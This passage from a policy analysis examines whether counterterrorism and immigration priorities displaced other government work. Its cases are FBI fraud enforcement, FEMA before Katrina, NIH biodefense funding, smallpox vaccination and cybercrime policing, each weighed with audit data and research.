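GAO called the evidence on federal crime enforcement inconclusive. Most of the rise in violent crime referrals came from the federal firearms bureau during a national campaign against gangs, so the rise might well have happened without any change at the FBI. The result for drugs also depends on which years are compared. The Inspector General counted a drop of 370 in other agencies' drug referrals between 2000 and 2004. The answer is clear only for bank fraud, where no other agency replaced the FBI.

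The FBI had raised the minimum loss for which it would open a bank fraud case. The number of agents working on bank frauds of less than $100,000 fell from 111 to 20, while the number working on larger ones fell only from 287 to 243. The Chicago office opened 114 of the smaller cases in 2000 and one in 2004. A federal prosecutor told GAO that criminals seemed to know about the thresholds and were passing counterfeit checks for amounts just below them.

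Local police mostly said they were unaffected. The Inspector General surveyed 3,514 state and local agencies, and 1,265 replied. For white-collar crime, 9% reported harm to their own investigations, 11% reported a benefit, 61% reported no effect, and the rest said the question did not apply. But at five of the seven federal prosecutors' offices that the auditors visited, officials said the FBI's shift away from financial crime had left a significant gap that no other agency filled. Both groups may be right, since a fraud that nobody investigates adds nothing to a police department's workload, but prosecutors notice when cases stop arriving. Prosecutors also noticed that the remaining fraud cases were weaker because the FBI had moved experienced investigators to counterterrorism.

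*The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) compared areas whose FBI offices shifted to counterterrorism to different degrees, relying partly on differences in the size of local Muslim populations. Where the shift was larger, referrals of white-collar cases fell more, and wire fraud, insider trading and fraud within financial institutions rose more. This is the best evidence that the transfers did harm, because national trends affected areas with large and small shifts alike. However, areas with large Muslim populations tend to be big cities, where fraud might have grown faster anyway. Fraud is also hard to measure. The government publishes no corporate crime rate, as *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out, so researchers depend on indirect signs.

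### Mortgage fraud before 2008

Some critics blame the transfers for the weak response to mortgage fraud before the financial crisis. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal division, warned that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic and do as much damage as the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Yet in 2007 only about 120 agents were working on it, compared with about 1,000 agents and forensic experts during that earlier crisis. Between 2000 and 2004 the FBI had taken 162 agents off bank fraud, enough to more than double the number working on mortgage fraud in 2007.

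The FBI still had 1,335 agents on financial crime in 2004. It could have assigned several hundred of them to mortgage fraud without taking any from counterterrorism, but it gave corporate fraud and health care fraud a higher priority. The move to counterterrorism left fewer fraud investigators, but it does not explain why so few of those who remained worked on mortgage fraud.

It is even harder to blame the transfers for the crisis itself. Many of the worst loans were legal. Lenders approved borrowers without checking their incomes because they could sell the loans on to investors. The Federal Reserve could have restricted this but did not adopt strong rules until 2008. The official inquiry into the crisis cited an estimate that fraud on mortgages made from 2005 to 2007 caused $112 billion in losses, while American households lost roughly $11 trillion in wealth. Ireland and Spain also had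 housing booms and crashes, with no comparable transfer of fraud investigators. A fully staffed FBI would probably have caught more fraudsters and saved some banks and borrowers a lot of money without preventing the crash.

### The transfers to immigration enforcement

In 2025 the Trump administration began moving federal agents on a similar scale, this time to immigration enforcement. According to figures Senator Mark Warner obtained that autumn, nearly a quarter of the FBI's agents were working on immigration. Bantz (2026) reports in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* that about 25,000 agents across the federal government were diverted. These headcounts may include people who helped only part-time, so they are not comparable with the full-time equivalents in the audits of 2003–2005.

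Bantz also reports that in 2025 tax fraud investigations fell by 63% and fines for violations related to money laundering fell by 54%. The transfers probably contributed, but the administration also relaxed some enforcement on purpose, for example by pausing foreign bribery cases in February 2025. Fines also depend heavily on a few big cases. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in October 2024, which makes that year a poor baseline.

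Counterintelligence gained from the FBI's reorganization after 2001 but is now among the areas losing staff. Lucas (2026), in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind*, attributes this to a focus on violent crime and immigration that leaves other priorities understaffed. In many field offices, counterintelligence squads have dropped to as little as half strength, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026).

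A law of July 2025 also gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about $75 billion in additional money over several years, and by January 2026 the agency said it had more than doubled its number of officers. Lucas's account suggests that the pressure on the FBI's other work had still not eased by the autumn of 2026, as it should have if the FBI had only been helping until the recruits arrived. Even a large budget for a new concern does not protect an older one if managers keep moving staff from the old work to the new.

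Managers can reverse a transfer quickly, but the work takes longer to recover. The FBI sent some agents back to counterterrorism after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. Houser (2026), in *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark*, argues that there is no reserve of equally trained investigators and that cases cannot be put on hold when investigators leave. Houser, a former ICE chief of staff, is a critic of the administration, but prosecutors made a similar complaint about fraud cases twenty years earlier.

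### The emergency agency and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, was independent until March 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the department mainly because of terrorism. In 2005 GAO calculated that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for police, firefighters and other emergency workers came from programs explicitly about terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic.

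Most of the terrorism grants were new, so these shares do not show that natural disaster programs lost money. The main grant that states could use for any kind of emergency was about $180 million in 2005 and had, if anything, grown since 2003. FEMA more clearly lost staff and authority. Many experienced officials left, and the department gave responsibility for most preparedness grants to another office. But some cuts had nothing to do with terrorism. In February 2001, before the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration proposed ending Project Impact, which helped towns reduce damage from floods and earthquakes.

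Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed about 1,400 people. Michael Brown, FEMA's former director, told a Senate committee that natural disasters had become the "stepchild" of the Department of Homeland Security. He said officials would have reacted at once to a report that terrorists had blown up a levee. Brown had resigned in disgrace and had a motive to blame the department, but other emergency managers had warned before the storm that FEMA was getting weaker.

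Congress held two large inquiries into Hurricane Katrina in 2006. The House committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, blamed every level of government. It criticized the late evacuation of New Orleans and the slow response of the secretary of homeland security, and it gave weight to the complaint that separating preparedness from FEMA had eroded the agency's readiness. The Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* blamed neglected warnings, poor decisions, failed communications and weak leadership. It proposed replacing FEMA with a stronger agency that would stay inside the Department of Homeland Security, which suggests the senators did not see the department's interest in terrorism as the main problem.

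The evidence that the shift to counterterrorism weakened FEMA's disaster response is mixed. FEMA was also notoriously slow to respond to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency and terrorism was a minor concern. Much of the flooding in New Orleans during Katrina happened because floodwalls failed, and they failed because of engineering mistakes the Army Corps of Engineers had made long before 2001. The most plausible loss from the shift is modest. In July 2004 officials rehearsed a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived, partly because FEMA was short of money for follow-up meetings. Finishing the plans would have cost very little compared with the terrorism grants, and might have saved lives.

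### Planning for all hazards

Defenders of the terrorism grants replied that good preparation helps in any disaster, an idea emergency managers call all-hazards planning. Whether a bomb or an earthquake destroys a building, a city needs working radios, hospital beds, shelters and a clear chain of command. GAO found in 2005 that most of the 36 capabilities on the department's list for emergency workers applied to both terrorism and other disasters. Preparing for natural disasters can also help after a terrorist attack. FEMA's urban search-and-rescue teams, developed largely for earthquakes, searched the ruins in Oklahoma City in 1995 and at the World Trade Center in 2001.

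Still, a list of shared capabilities does not show what cities bought. A radio is useful in any emergency, but a nerve-gas suit does not help rescue people from rooftops in a flood. New Orleans needed boats, and buses with drivers. A hurricane also gives several days' warning, so evacuating beforehand matters much more than it does for a surprise attack. The more strictly a grant's rules require a link to terrorism, the less likely the grant is to pay for boats and evacuation buses.

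In October 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but gave it back most of the preparedness work and restricted the secretary's power to take away its functions. The agency's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 was widely considered much better than its response to Katrina. FEMA still shared a department with counterterrorism, but it had regained much of its authority and had capable leaders.

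## Biodefense money and the microbiologists' protest of 2005

The FBI dealt with terrorism largely by reassigning existing staff, but in medical research the US government mostly supplied new money. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. From 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, received about $1.5 billion a year for biodefense, mainly for research on vaccines, drugs and tests against biological weapons. About 95% of this money went through one institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). AIDS research took more than 20 years to reach a budget of that size, according to *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003).

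By 2005, hundreds of microbiologists were convinced that biodefense funding had taken resources from other research. That should not have happened if the funding was additional, meaning that nobody would have provided it without the attacks.

### The open letter

In March 2005 *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues), addressed to the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. All of them had received NIH grants for work on bacteria or fungi or had served on the committees that award those grants. They called the shift towards biodefense a misdirection of priorities and a crisis for their field.

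Ebright searched NIH's public database for grants and sorted them into three groups by the type of microbe studied. Weapons agents were those the government considered likely weapons, such as the microbes that cause anthrax and plague, diseases that are rare in the United States. Other pathogens were those that cause more common diseases, such as tuberculosis and syphilis. Model organisms were those that biologists study to learn how bacteria work in general. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, so the last column gives the change in grants per year.

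| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other pathogens | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model organisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

After this adjustment, other pathogens and model organisms together lost nearly half as many grants as weapons agents gained. This displacement rate is not reliable, because it is correct only if grant numbers would have stayed at their earlier level without biodefense, and NIH's whole budget was growing fast. The counts also seem to cover different grants, those from all of NIAID for weapons agents but only those from four review panels for the other two groups.

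### The institute's reply

Zerhouni declined to comment at first, so NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, answered for the agency. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that his main defense was that the money was new. He said the country's leaders had decided to spend it on biodefense, and if NIH had turned it down, other departments would have spent it without NIH's usual scientific review.

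NIAID's official reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), supports this with the institute's own figures. "Ordinary" here means everything except biodefense, and the grant numbers include grants that began in earlier years.

| Year | Ordinary budget, $ million | Biodefense budget, $ million | Ordinary grants | Biodefense grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,744 | 33 | 3,168 | 82 |
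| 2001 | 1,999 | 42 | 3,242 | 95 |
| 2002 | 2,153 | 187 | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | 2,445 | 1,162 | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | 2,542 | 1,600 | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 (estimate) | 2,646 | 1,658 | 3,280 | 887 |

The ordinary budget grew by 52% in five years. The number of ordinary grants fell by 198 after 2003, although spending on them kept rising. NIAID attributes the drop to the growing cost of each grant, which rose on average from about $426,000 to $495,000 in two years. In 2004 applicants for ordinary grants succeeded almost as often as applicants for biodefense grants (23.5% and 25.9%).

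NIAID also criticized the letter's method. The four panels were only a fraction of those that reviewed the institute's successful applications in bacterial physiology, of which there were 21 in 2000 and 30 in 2004. Keyword searches of the database were also unreliable, because more abstracts mentioned plague than described research on the plague bacterium. The new money probably made this problem worse, because it gave scientists who studied a harmless relative of anthrax a good reason to mention anthrax in their applications. That mention could move a grant from one of Ebright's groups to another even if the research stayed the same.

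Finally, the institute argued that biodefense research also helps against natural disease. Its list of biodefense priorities had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, SARS, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding rose by 105% for tuberculosis research and by 270% for *Salmonella* research, partly because of biodefense money. The program that the signers were protesting was therefore funding research on some of the diseases they wanted NIH to take more seriously.

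But a disease can be on the list and receive very little money. NIAID gave these increases only as percentages, so readers could not tell how much money was involved. *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007) cites the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who said the government was spending more than ten times as much on anthrax research as on influenza research, although influenza killed about 36,000 Americans a year. *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2005) reprints a letter in which David Fidler warned that billions of dollars for anthrax and tularemia would not help if avian influenza became a pandemic.

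### Why the two sets of figures disagree

For a meeting with microbiologists in May 2005, NIH (2005) counted the awards from the letter's four panels again. It included awards from the temporary special panels attached to those four, which the letter had left out.

| Field and type of panel | Awards in 2000 | Awards in 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbial physiology and genetics, regular panels only | 90 | 41 | −54% |
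| Microbial physiology and genetics, with special panels | 119 | 86 | −28% |
| Bacteriology and mycology, regular panels only | 132 | 78 | −41% |
| Bacteriology and mycology, with special panels | 157 | 156 | −1% |

Awards from the regular panels fell by 46%, which is the decline the signers had noticed. With special panels included, the fall was only 12%. The true loss for ordinary research was probably between these figures, because some of the special panels' awards were for biodefense.

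Microbial physiology and genetics, the field closest to the signers' model organisms, did lose 33 awards, but only 5 of those were at NIAID. Another 18 were at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biology and did not receive the biodefense money. NIGMS made between 72 and 84 awards a year in this field until 2003, then 65 in 2004.

The timing suggests a different cause. Congress roughly doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and then growth almost stopped. Scientists who had entered the field during the boom kept applying, and NIAID reports that applications across NIH rose from 34,710 in 2003 to 43,069 in 2005. Grants would have become harder to win even without biodefense spending. Seventy-seven of NIH's own scientists wrote a second letter about the neglect of basic research, and Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that they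 avoided blaming biodefense.

### Whether the money was additional

NIAID's accounts imply a displacement rate close to zero. If the institute's ordinary research had grown at the same rate as the rest of NIH outside biodefense, it would have received $2,623 million in 2005. It received $2,646 million, or $23 million more.

This comparison cannot detect a loss spread across the whole of NIH, and there is some reason to suspect one. Congress had promised to double NIH's budget, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. In 2003 NIH had only $25 billion for everything except biodefense, so it got close to the target only by counting the biodefense money. If Congress would otherwise have kept its promise by giving the same $1.5 billion to ordinary research, the biodefense money added nothing to NIH's total, and the displacement rate for NIH as a whole was 1. If Congress would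 otherwise have fallen short because the federal budget was back in deficit, the rate was 0. NIAID states that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less, but nobody can check this.

Even at a rate of 1, the loss to microbiology would have been modest. NIAID received about a tenth of NIH's ordinary budget, so if Congress had spread the $1.5 billion evenly, the institute's ordinary research would have gained about $150 million, or 6%. Most of the loss would have fallen on cancer, heart disease and other fields whose researchers had no part in the protest.

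In one case NIAID certainly did take money from other research. In 2003 the White House budget office made it responsible for developing and buying a new anthrax vaccine. Fauci told Birmingham that the budget office had agreed to add $250 million for this, but that Congress removed the money because it did not want NIH buying medicines, leaving him with "an unfunded mandate". NIAID spread the cost, by then $233 million, over two years. According to Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars* (2003), the share for 2003 was $145 million, of which a quarter came from AIDS research, a quarter from other non-biodefense research and half from biodefense. The institute found the money by shortening grants, so a five-year grant ended after four and a half years.

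Ordinary research therefore lost about $72 million, or 3% of its budget for the year. The displacement rate for the vaccine was about 0.3, since biodefense funds were to cover the whole cost in 2004. The loss was small compared with that year's growth in the ordinary budget, but it contradicts NIAID's later statement that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources". A separate fund protects other programs only while it covers everything the government wants done about the new threat.

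### Investigators, laboratories and reviewers

Congress can provide a billion dollars in a year, but training a microbiologist takes about a decade, so the program had to recruit most of its first scientists from other fields even if none of the money came from other research. The Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biodefense, found that 97% of the lead scientists on NIAID grants for six weapons agents between 2001 and 2005 were new to such research, according to Daily Kos. This count does not show what they gave up, since some were starting their careers and others may have kept their old projects going.

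Carol Gross, who studies *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the pull of biodefense money on young and established scientists was harmful. UCSF (2005) quotes her as saying that many excellent colleagues had failed to get grants and that the effect on the community was "pretty devastating". Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* describes Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist in Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen and was wondering whether to switch to biodefense. NIAID welcomed such moves. It pointed out that influenza researchers had been well placed to work on SARS when it appeared, and saw no harm to influenza research.

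A scientist who switches to weapons agents may also discover less. Stanley Falkow, a leading researcher on how bacteria cause disease, argued that basic discoveries are much harder to make with weapons agents than with model systems, and that new vaccines and treatments depend on those discoveries. The blogger Mike the Mad Biologist quotes Falkow in *Microbiologists Overwhelmingly Oppose Bioterrorism Funding* (2006) and adds that model organisms make it easier to find interesting hypotheses. Work on anthrax or plague also requires secure laboratories and special safety procedures. If Falkow was right, the shift could have slowed progress against weapons agents as well as ordinary disease, and a displacement rate in dollars or staff would not measure that slowdown.

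A large part of the new money went to building laboratories at first. According to NIAID, construction cost $373 million in 2003, and research grants fell from 64.5% of the institute's spending to 47.4%. Spending on those grants still rose, from $1.51 billion to $1.76 billion. Zerhouni (2006), in *Investing in NIH is Ensuring a Healthier Future*, acknowledges that building secure laboratories temporarily reduced basic science's share of NIH's budget, but says the share was higher in 2005 than in 1998.

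The protest was also about who judged applications. In the two fields NIH counted, special panels handled 17% of applications in 2000 and 48% in 2004. NIAID said that biodefense and other proposals from individual scientists went through the same regular panels, but it used its own special panels for proposals it had invited on biodefense topics with money set aside for them. An anthrax project could win some of this money without competing against a better project on *E. coli*. Similar success rates do not show that the standards were similar, because the applications may have differed in quality.

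The signers asked NIH for new programs in basic microbial science, a definition of biodefense broad enough to include such science, and the same review panels for basic and biodefense research. They did not ask NIH to cut biodefense, but in effect they were asking for a share of the new money. Ebright told Ross two years later that NIH had made no substantive changes.

### Smallpox vaccination and local health departments

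Local health departments had a stronger case that biodefense was taking resources from them. On 13 December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories, in case terrorists released it. State plans called for offering the vaccine to 439,584 people. Officials spoke of vaccinating about 500,000 people in 30 days and up to 10 million later, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005).

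Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. Ten weeks later, about 6% of the volunteers sought for the first stage had received the vaccine, as Congress's auditors reported in *Smallpox Vaccination*. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had been vaccinated, or about 9% of those named in the state plans. Many health workers were reluctant to accept a vaccine with known risks when the government said it knew of no imminent attack. Until April 2003, there was no plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine. Reports of heart problems in late March cut the pace from 3,000–5,000 people a week to fewer than 1,500.

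Some health departments set aside other work to prepare for the smallpox campaign. Memphis put some childhood immunizations and diabetes screenings on hold, and Camden County in New Jersey canceled family planning clinics, according to CBS News. Infection Control Today's *NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness* reports that in a survey by the national association of local health departments, 35% of 718 respondents said the campaign was already harming other public health programs. In the same survey, 58% said it was hurting their preparations for other kinds of bioterrorism.

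The people complaining wanted more federal money, but their complaints are believable because the departments had so little time. The association estimated the full cost of each vaccination at $154–284. At that rate, 40,000 vaccinations would have cost $6–11 million, a tiny part of the $940 million the federal government had given for bioterrorism preparedness. The departments were probably shorter of staff time than of money. They had to plan for ten times as many people as eventually came, and few could hire and train extra nurses in 30 days.

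Some departments gained from the work. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* describes a survey in which about half of the agencies said bioterrorism planning had taken something away from other programs, while a third said preparedness planning had helped them, especially by improving relations with local partners. The monkeypox outbreak in the American Midwest in May 2003 tested some of the new arrangements, and many departments later drew on their mass vaccination plans during the 2009 influenza pandemic. But the Institute of Medicine found that nobody had systematically assessed how prepared the country was for smallpox after the campaign, so it is impossible to say whether the gains outweighed the lost screenings and clinics.

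Federal funding for this work fell from its original level. At a Senate hearing in February 2005, Senator Edward Kennedy objected to a proposed 12% cut in the programs that strengthen health agencies (U.S. Senate, *Biodefense*, 2005). A health department that hires nurses with temporary funding may have to dismiss them before the next outbreak.

### Ebola, mpox and COVID-19

In *Biodefense Research*, five members of the government's biosecurity advisory board (Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2008) defended the investment. They argued that it had built laboratories and trained staff useful against all infectious diseases, and that anthrax research had improved understanding of the immune system. Their editorial followed allegations that a government scientist had mailed the anthrax letters. It gave few specific results, and later outbreaks provide better evidence of whether the investment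 had these wider benefits.

The clearest benefit of biodefense money was in treating Ebola. Drug companies had little reason to work on a disease that mostly struck poor African communities, but the US government feared it could be used as a weapon. The Daily Signal reports that Project BioShield, a 2004 biodefense law, supported the development of several early treatments. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, about a third of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with about half of those given either of two other drugs. NIAID scientists had developed one of the antibody treatments, and federal biodefense money had supported the other. Probably no one else would have paid for this work on the same scale.

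Biodefense spending had mixed results against mpox, the disease formerly called monkeypox. The vaccine health departments used in the 2022 outbreak existed because the government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine. But the United States had let millions of older doses expire and had very few ready when the outbreak began. Tecovirimat, a drug developed for smallpox, did not make mpox sores heal faster in later trials.

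COVID-19 gives the microbiologists of 2005 some support, because research on an ordinary disease helped prepare the world for it. An important step towards the vaccines was learning how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, and that method came partly from research on RSV, a common childhood infection. But the new secure laboratories were also useful for studying the virus, and coronaviruses had been on NIAID's biodefense list since SARS.

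The UPMC Center for Health Security, which tracked federal biodefense budgets, classified about 88% of the $6.7 billion requested for 2014 as going to programs with both biodefense and other aims, and the remaining 12% as going to biodefense alone. The 88% figure does not show how much of the money helped against natural disease, because it includes a program's whole budget even if its other aim is minor.

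### The institute's priorities in 2025 and 2026

In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIAID's spending on research centers, training and other research by about 36% each. Congress instead kept NIH's total budget roughly level. In August 2025 the health department also ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that another of its agencies had funded. Early in 2026 NIH's leaders said NIAID would stop prioritizing biodefense and pandemic preparedness and would focus on infections and immune diseases that affect Americans now.

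The signers of 2005 had also wanted NIH to give more weight to diseases that were already killing people. But they wanted more basic microbiology too, and the proposed cuts would have reduced the training and research centers it depends on. If Congress had accepted the request, biodefense could have lost its priority without any of the money going to ordinary microbiology.

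## "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and everyday cybercrime

Critics of cybersecurity policy make a complaint similar to that of the microbiologists who protested in 2005, but they have much less numerical evidence than the microbiologists, who could count grants. For decades American officials warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple power, transport and banking and kill people. The critics think these warnings exaggerated a remote danger and encouraged military responses. Some add that the warnings drew attention away from ordinary online crime, such as fraud, extortion and theft.

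### From a novel to Panetta's speech

The phrase began as "electronic Pearl Harbor", which the technology writer Winn Schwartau used in 1991 while promoting a novel. By 1995 it had reached the defense industry. Elon University's collection of old predictions includes one from Ronald Gove of the contractor Science Applications International, who thought an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience". In 1998 Senator Jon Kyl told a hearing that Pearl Harbor was too mild a comparison, according to Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*. That same year, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* in Issues in Science and Technology objected that the frightening scenarios had remained only scenarios.

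*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the phrase from 1991 to 2016 and finds that throughout that period it nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on infrastructure. Government officials did the most to spread the phrase, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

The best-known use of the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" came on 11 October 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta spoke to business leaders in New York. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) acknowledged public worry about criminals who steal identities and business secrets, but said the "even greater danger" went beyond crime. He warned that attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid. His department was already spending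 more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity, and he wanted to increase that.

Panetta therefore openly ranked catastrophe above crime. But he also asked Congress to set baseline security standards for power plants, waterworks and pipelines, partly because too few companies had taken even basic precautions, which also protect against ordinary thieves.

### What the critics claimed

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared the warnings to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. They mainly criticized the bestseller *Cyber War* (2010) by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake, which described an attack that would kill several thousand Americans and wreck the country's infrastructure within 15 minutes. Clarke and Knake suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the American blackout of 2003 and that hackers had caused one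 in Brazil in 2007. Investigators found that no malicious software had contributed to the American blackout, which they blamed partly on overgrown trees, and that soot on insulators had caused the Brazilian one.

Brito and Watkins also noted that communities in 18 states competed for the headquarters of the military's new Cyber Command, and that Bossier, Louisiana, began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. The money at stake is a good reason to check the claims of contractors and local politicians, though a danger can be real even when people profit from it.

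Brito and Watkins thought the owners of private networks might be best placed to protect themselves against theft and espionage, and they did not complain of too little policing. The distraction argument depends on nearly the opposite view.

Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, comes closer to a distraction argument. Lawson thought that talk of war risked diverting attention and resources from more realistic but less dramatic threats, and that it implied military solutions although most of what people called cyberwar was crime, espionage or political protest. Lawson also argued that even a successful attack on infrastructure would probably not cause social collapse, since people had coped well with bombing, blackouts and hurricanes. In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially violent, serve as a means to an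 end and have a political purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions, and classified past attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

Lawson and Middleton later emphasized the metaphor's effect on election security rather than on crime-fighting. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), they call it a "dangerous distraction" that left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. They quote the security analyst James Lewis, who said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure. But they also report that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress before the Russian attacks that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. If the country's top intelligence official had rejected the metaphor, it can hardly be the whole reason the government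 was unprepared. Campaign staff might also have fallen for fake emails even if the government had been better prepared.

### What cybercrime costs

In February 2011 the British government published an estimate that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. The estimate came from Detica, part of the arms company BAE Systems, and £21 billion of the total was companies' supposed losses from espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers to set out what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

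In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues divided the costs into three parts. Direct losses are what victims lose, including the time they spend recovering. Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, for example when people avoid online banking. Defense costs include antivirus software, fraud detection and police. The table gives some of their yearly estimates for Britain, in dollars.

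| Item | Type of cost | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake antivirus software | Direct | $5 million |
| Online payment card fraud | Direct | $210 million |
| Shoppers' loss of confidence because of payment fraud | Indirect | $700 million |
| Cleaning up infected computers | Indirect | $500 million |
| Companies' general defenses | Defense | $500 million |
| Antivirus software | Defense | $170 million |
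| Police and other law enforcement | Defense | $15 million |

The researchers refused to add up their figures because many were extremely rough, and they feared people would quote a total without the caveats.

Anderson and colleagues found that criminals earn far less from the newer crimes than those crimes cost everyone else. The operators of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam. Britain spent about 11 times as much on antivirus software as on policing cybercrime. The researchers concluded that countries should perhaps spend less on antivirus software and firewalls, and certainly "an awful lot more" on catching criminals.

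Spam may earn so little because filters work, so high defense costs do not by themselves show that the defenses are wasteful. A better argument for policing is that a few gangs are behind many of the incidents. Arresting one gang can protect millions of people, whereas an antivirus license protects one computer. But many gangs work from countries that will not arrest them. Anderson and colleagues say that Russia had not cooperated enough for police to stop the spammers.

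*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the group's 2019 update, made the same recommendation. By then about half of all property crime was online, by both number and value. One of the researchers, Clayton (2020), estimated losses from the new computer crimes at about 10 cents per person and defense spending at about $100, although the 2019 study put the cost of defense in the tens of dollars.

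Anderson and colleagues blamed weak policing on national borders and inflated statistics about ordinary cybercrime, not on talk of cyberwar. Borders give police little reason to chase a distant gang that robs people mostly in other countries. Exaggerated counts of phishing websites and attackers persuaded some police forces that the problem was too large and diffuse to tackle. That belief resembles the fatalism that some climate scientists fear, and it could arise without any warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

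### Why the totals are unreliable

Most estimates of total losses come from surveys, and a few answers can dominate the result. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 people in a country of 50 million adults, so each answer represents 25,000 people. One respondent who wrongly reports losing £40,000 adds £1 billion to the national total. Underreporting can't cancel out such errors, because nobody can report a negative loss. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, made this argument in "Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" (2011). They found that two respondents' answers to a 2006 American survey of identity theft would have added $37 billion to the estimate.

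Estimates of cybercrime depend as much on definitions as on arithmetic. When Britain moved welfare claims online, the same lie on a claim became a computer crime. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) cites a Home Office estimate of £1.1 billion for British cybercrime in 2015–16, about 4% of the Detica figure. The two estimates cover different things, so the ratio does not measure Detica's error.

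Counts of complaints to the police avoid the multiplication problem but leave out victims who never report. The FBI's complaint center received just over 350,000 complaints in 2018 and 859,532 in 2024. Reported losses in 2024 were $16.6 billion, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud. Reported losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, were only $12.4 million, but that figure usually excludes lost business, which is often the largest cost.

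Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* estimates that fewer than 1% of cyber incidents lead to an arrest. The data are incomplete, and one gang may commit thousands of offenses, so the share of criminals police catch could be much higher than 1%. Still, the estimate suggests that fraudsters face little risk of arrest.

### Who received the cyber money

Britain provides the better evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe took money from policing. Its 2010 national security strategy put both cyberattacks by other states and large-scale cybercrime in the top tier of risks, and the government promised £650 million over four years for cybersecurity. It planned to give 59% of this to the intelligence agencies, 14% to the Ministry of Defence and 10% to the Home Office, which is responsible for policing.

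This division was arguably lopsided, but Anderson and colleagues report that police received an extra £30 million over the same four years, which roughly tripled their cybercrime budget from about $5 million a year to $15 million. If police would otherwise have kept their old budget, they gained £30 million while intelligence agencies and the military gained about £475 million, a displacement rate of about −0.06. The rate would be positive only if police would have more than tripled the budget without the extra money, at a time when total police funding in England and Wales was falling by nearly a fifth after inflation.

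In 2022 a British parliamentary committee reported that fraud of all kinds made up about 40% of crime but still received only 2% of police funding. Most of the other 98% goes to ordinary police work on burglary, violence and other crimes, so fraud competes for detectives' time mainly with these crimes rather than with cyberwar.

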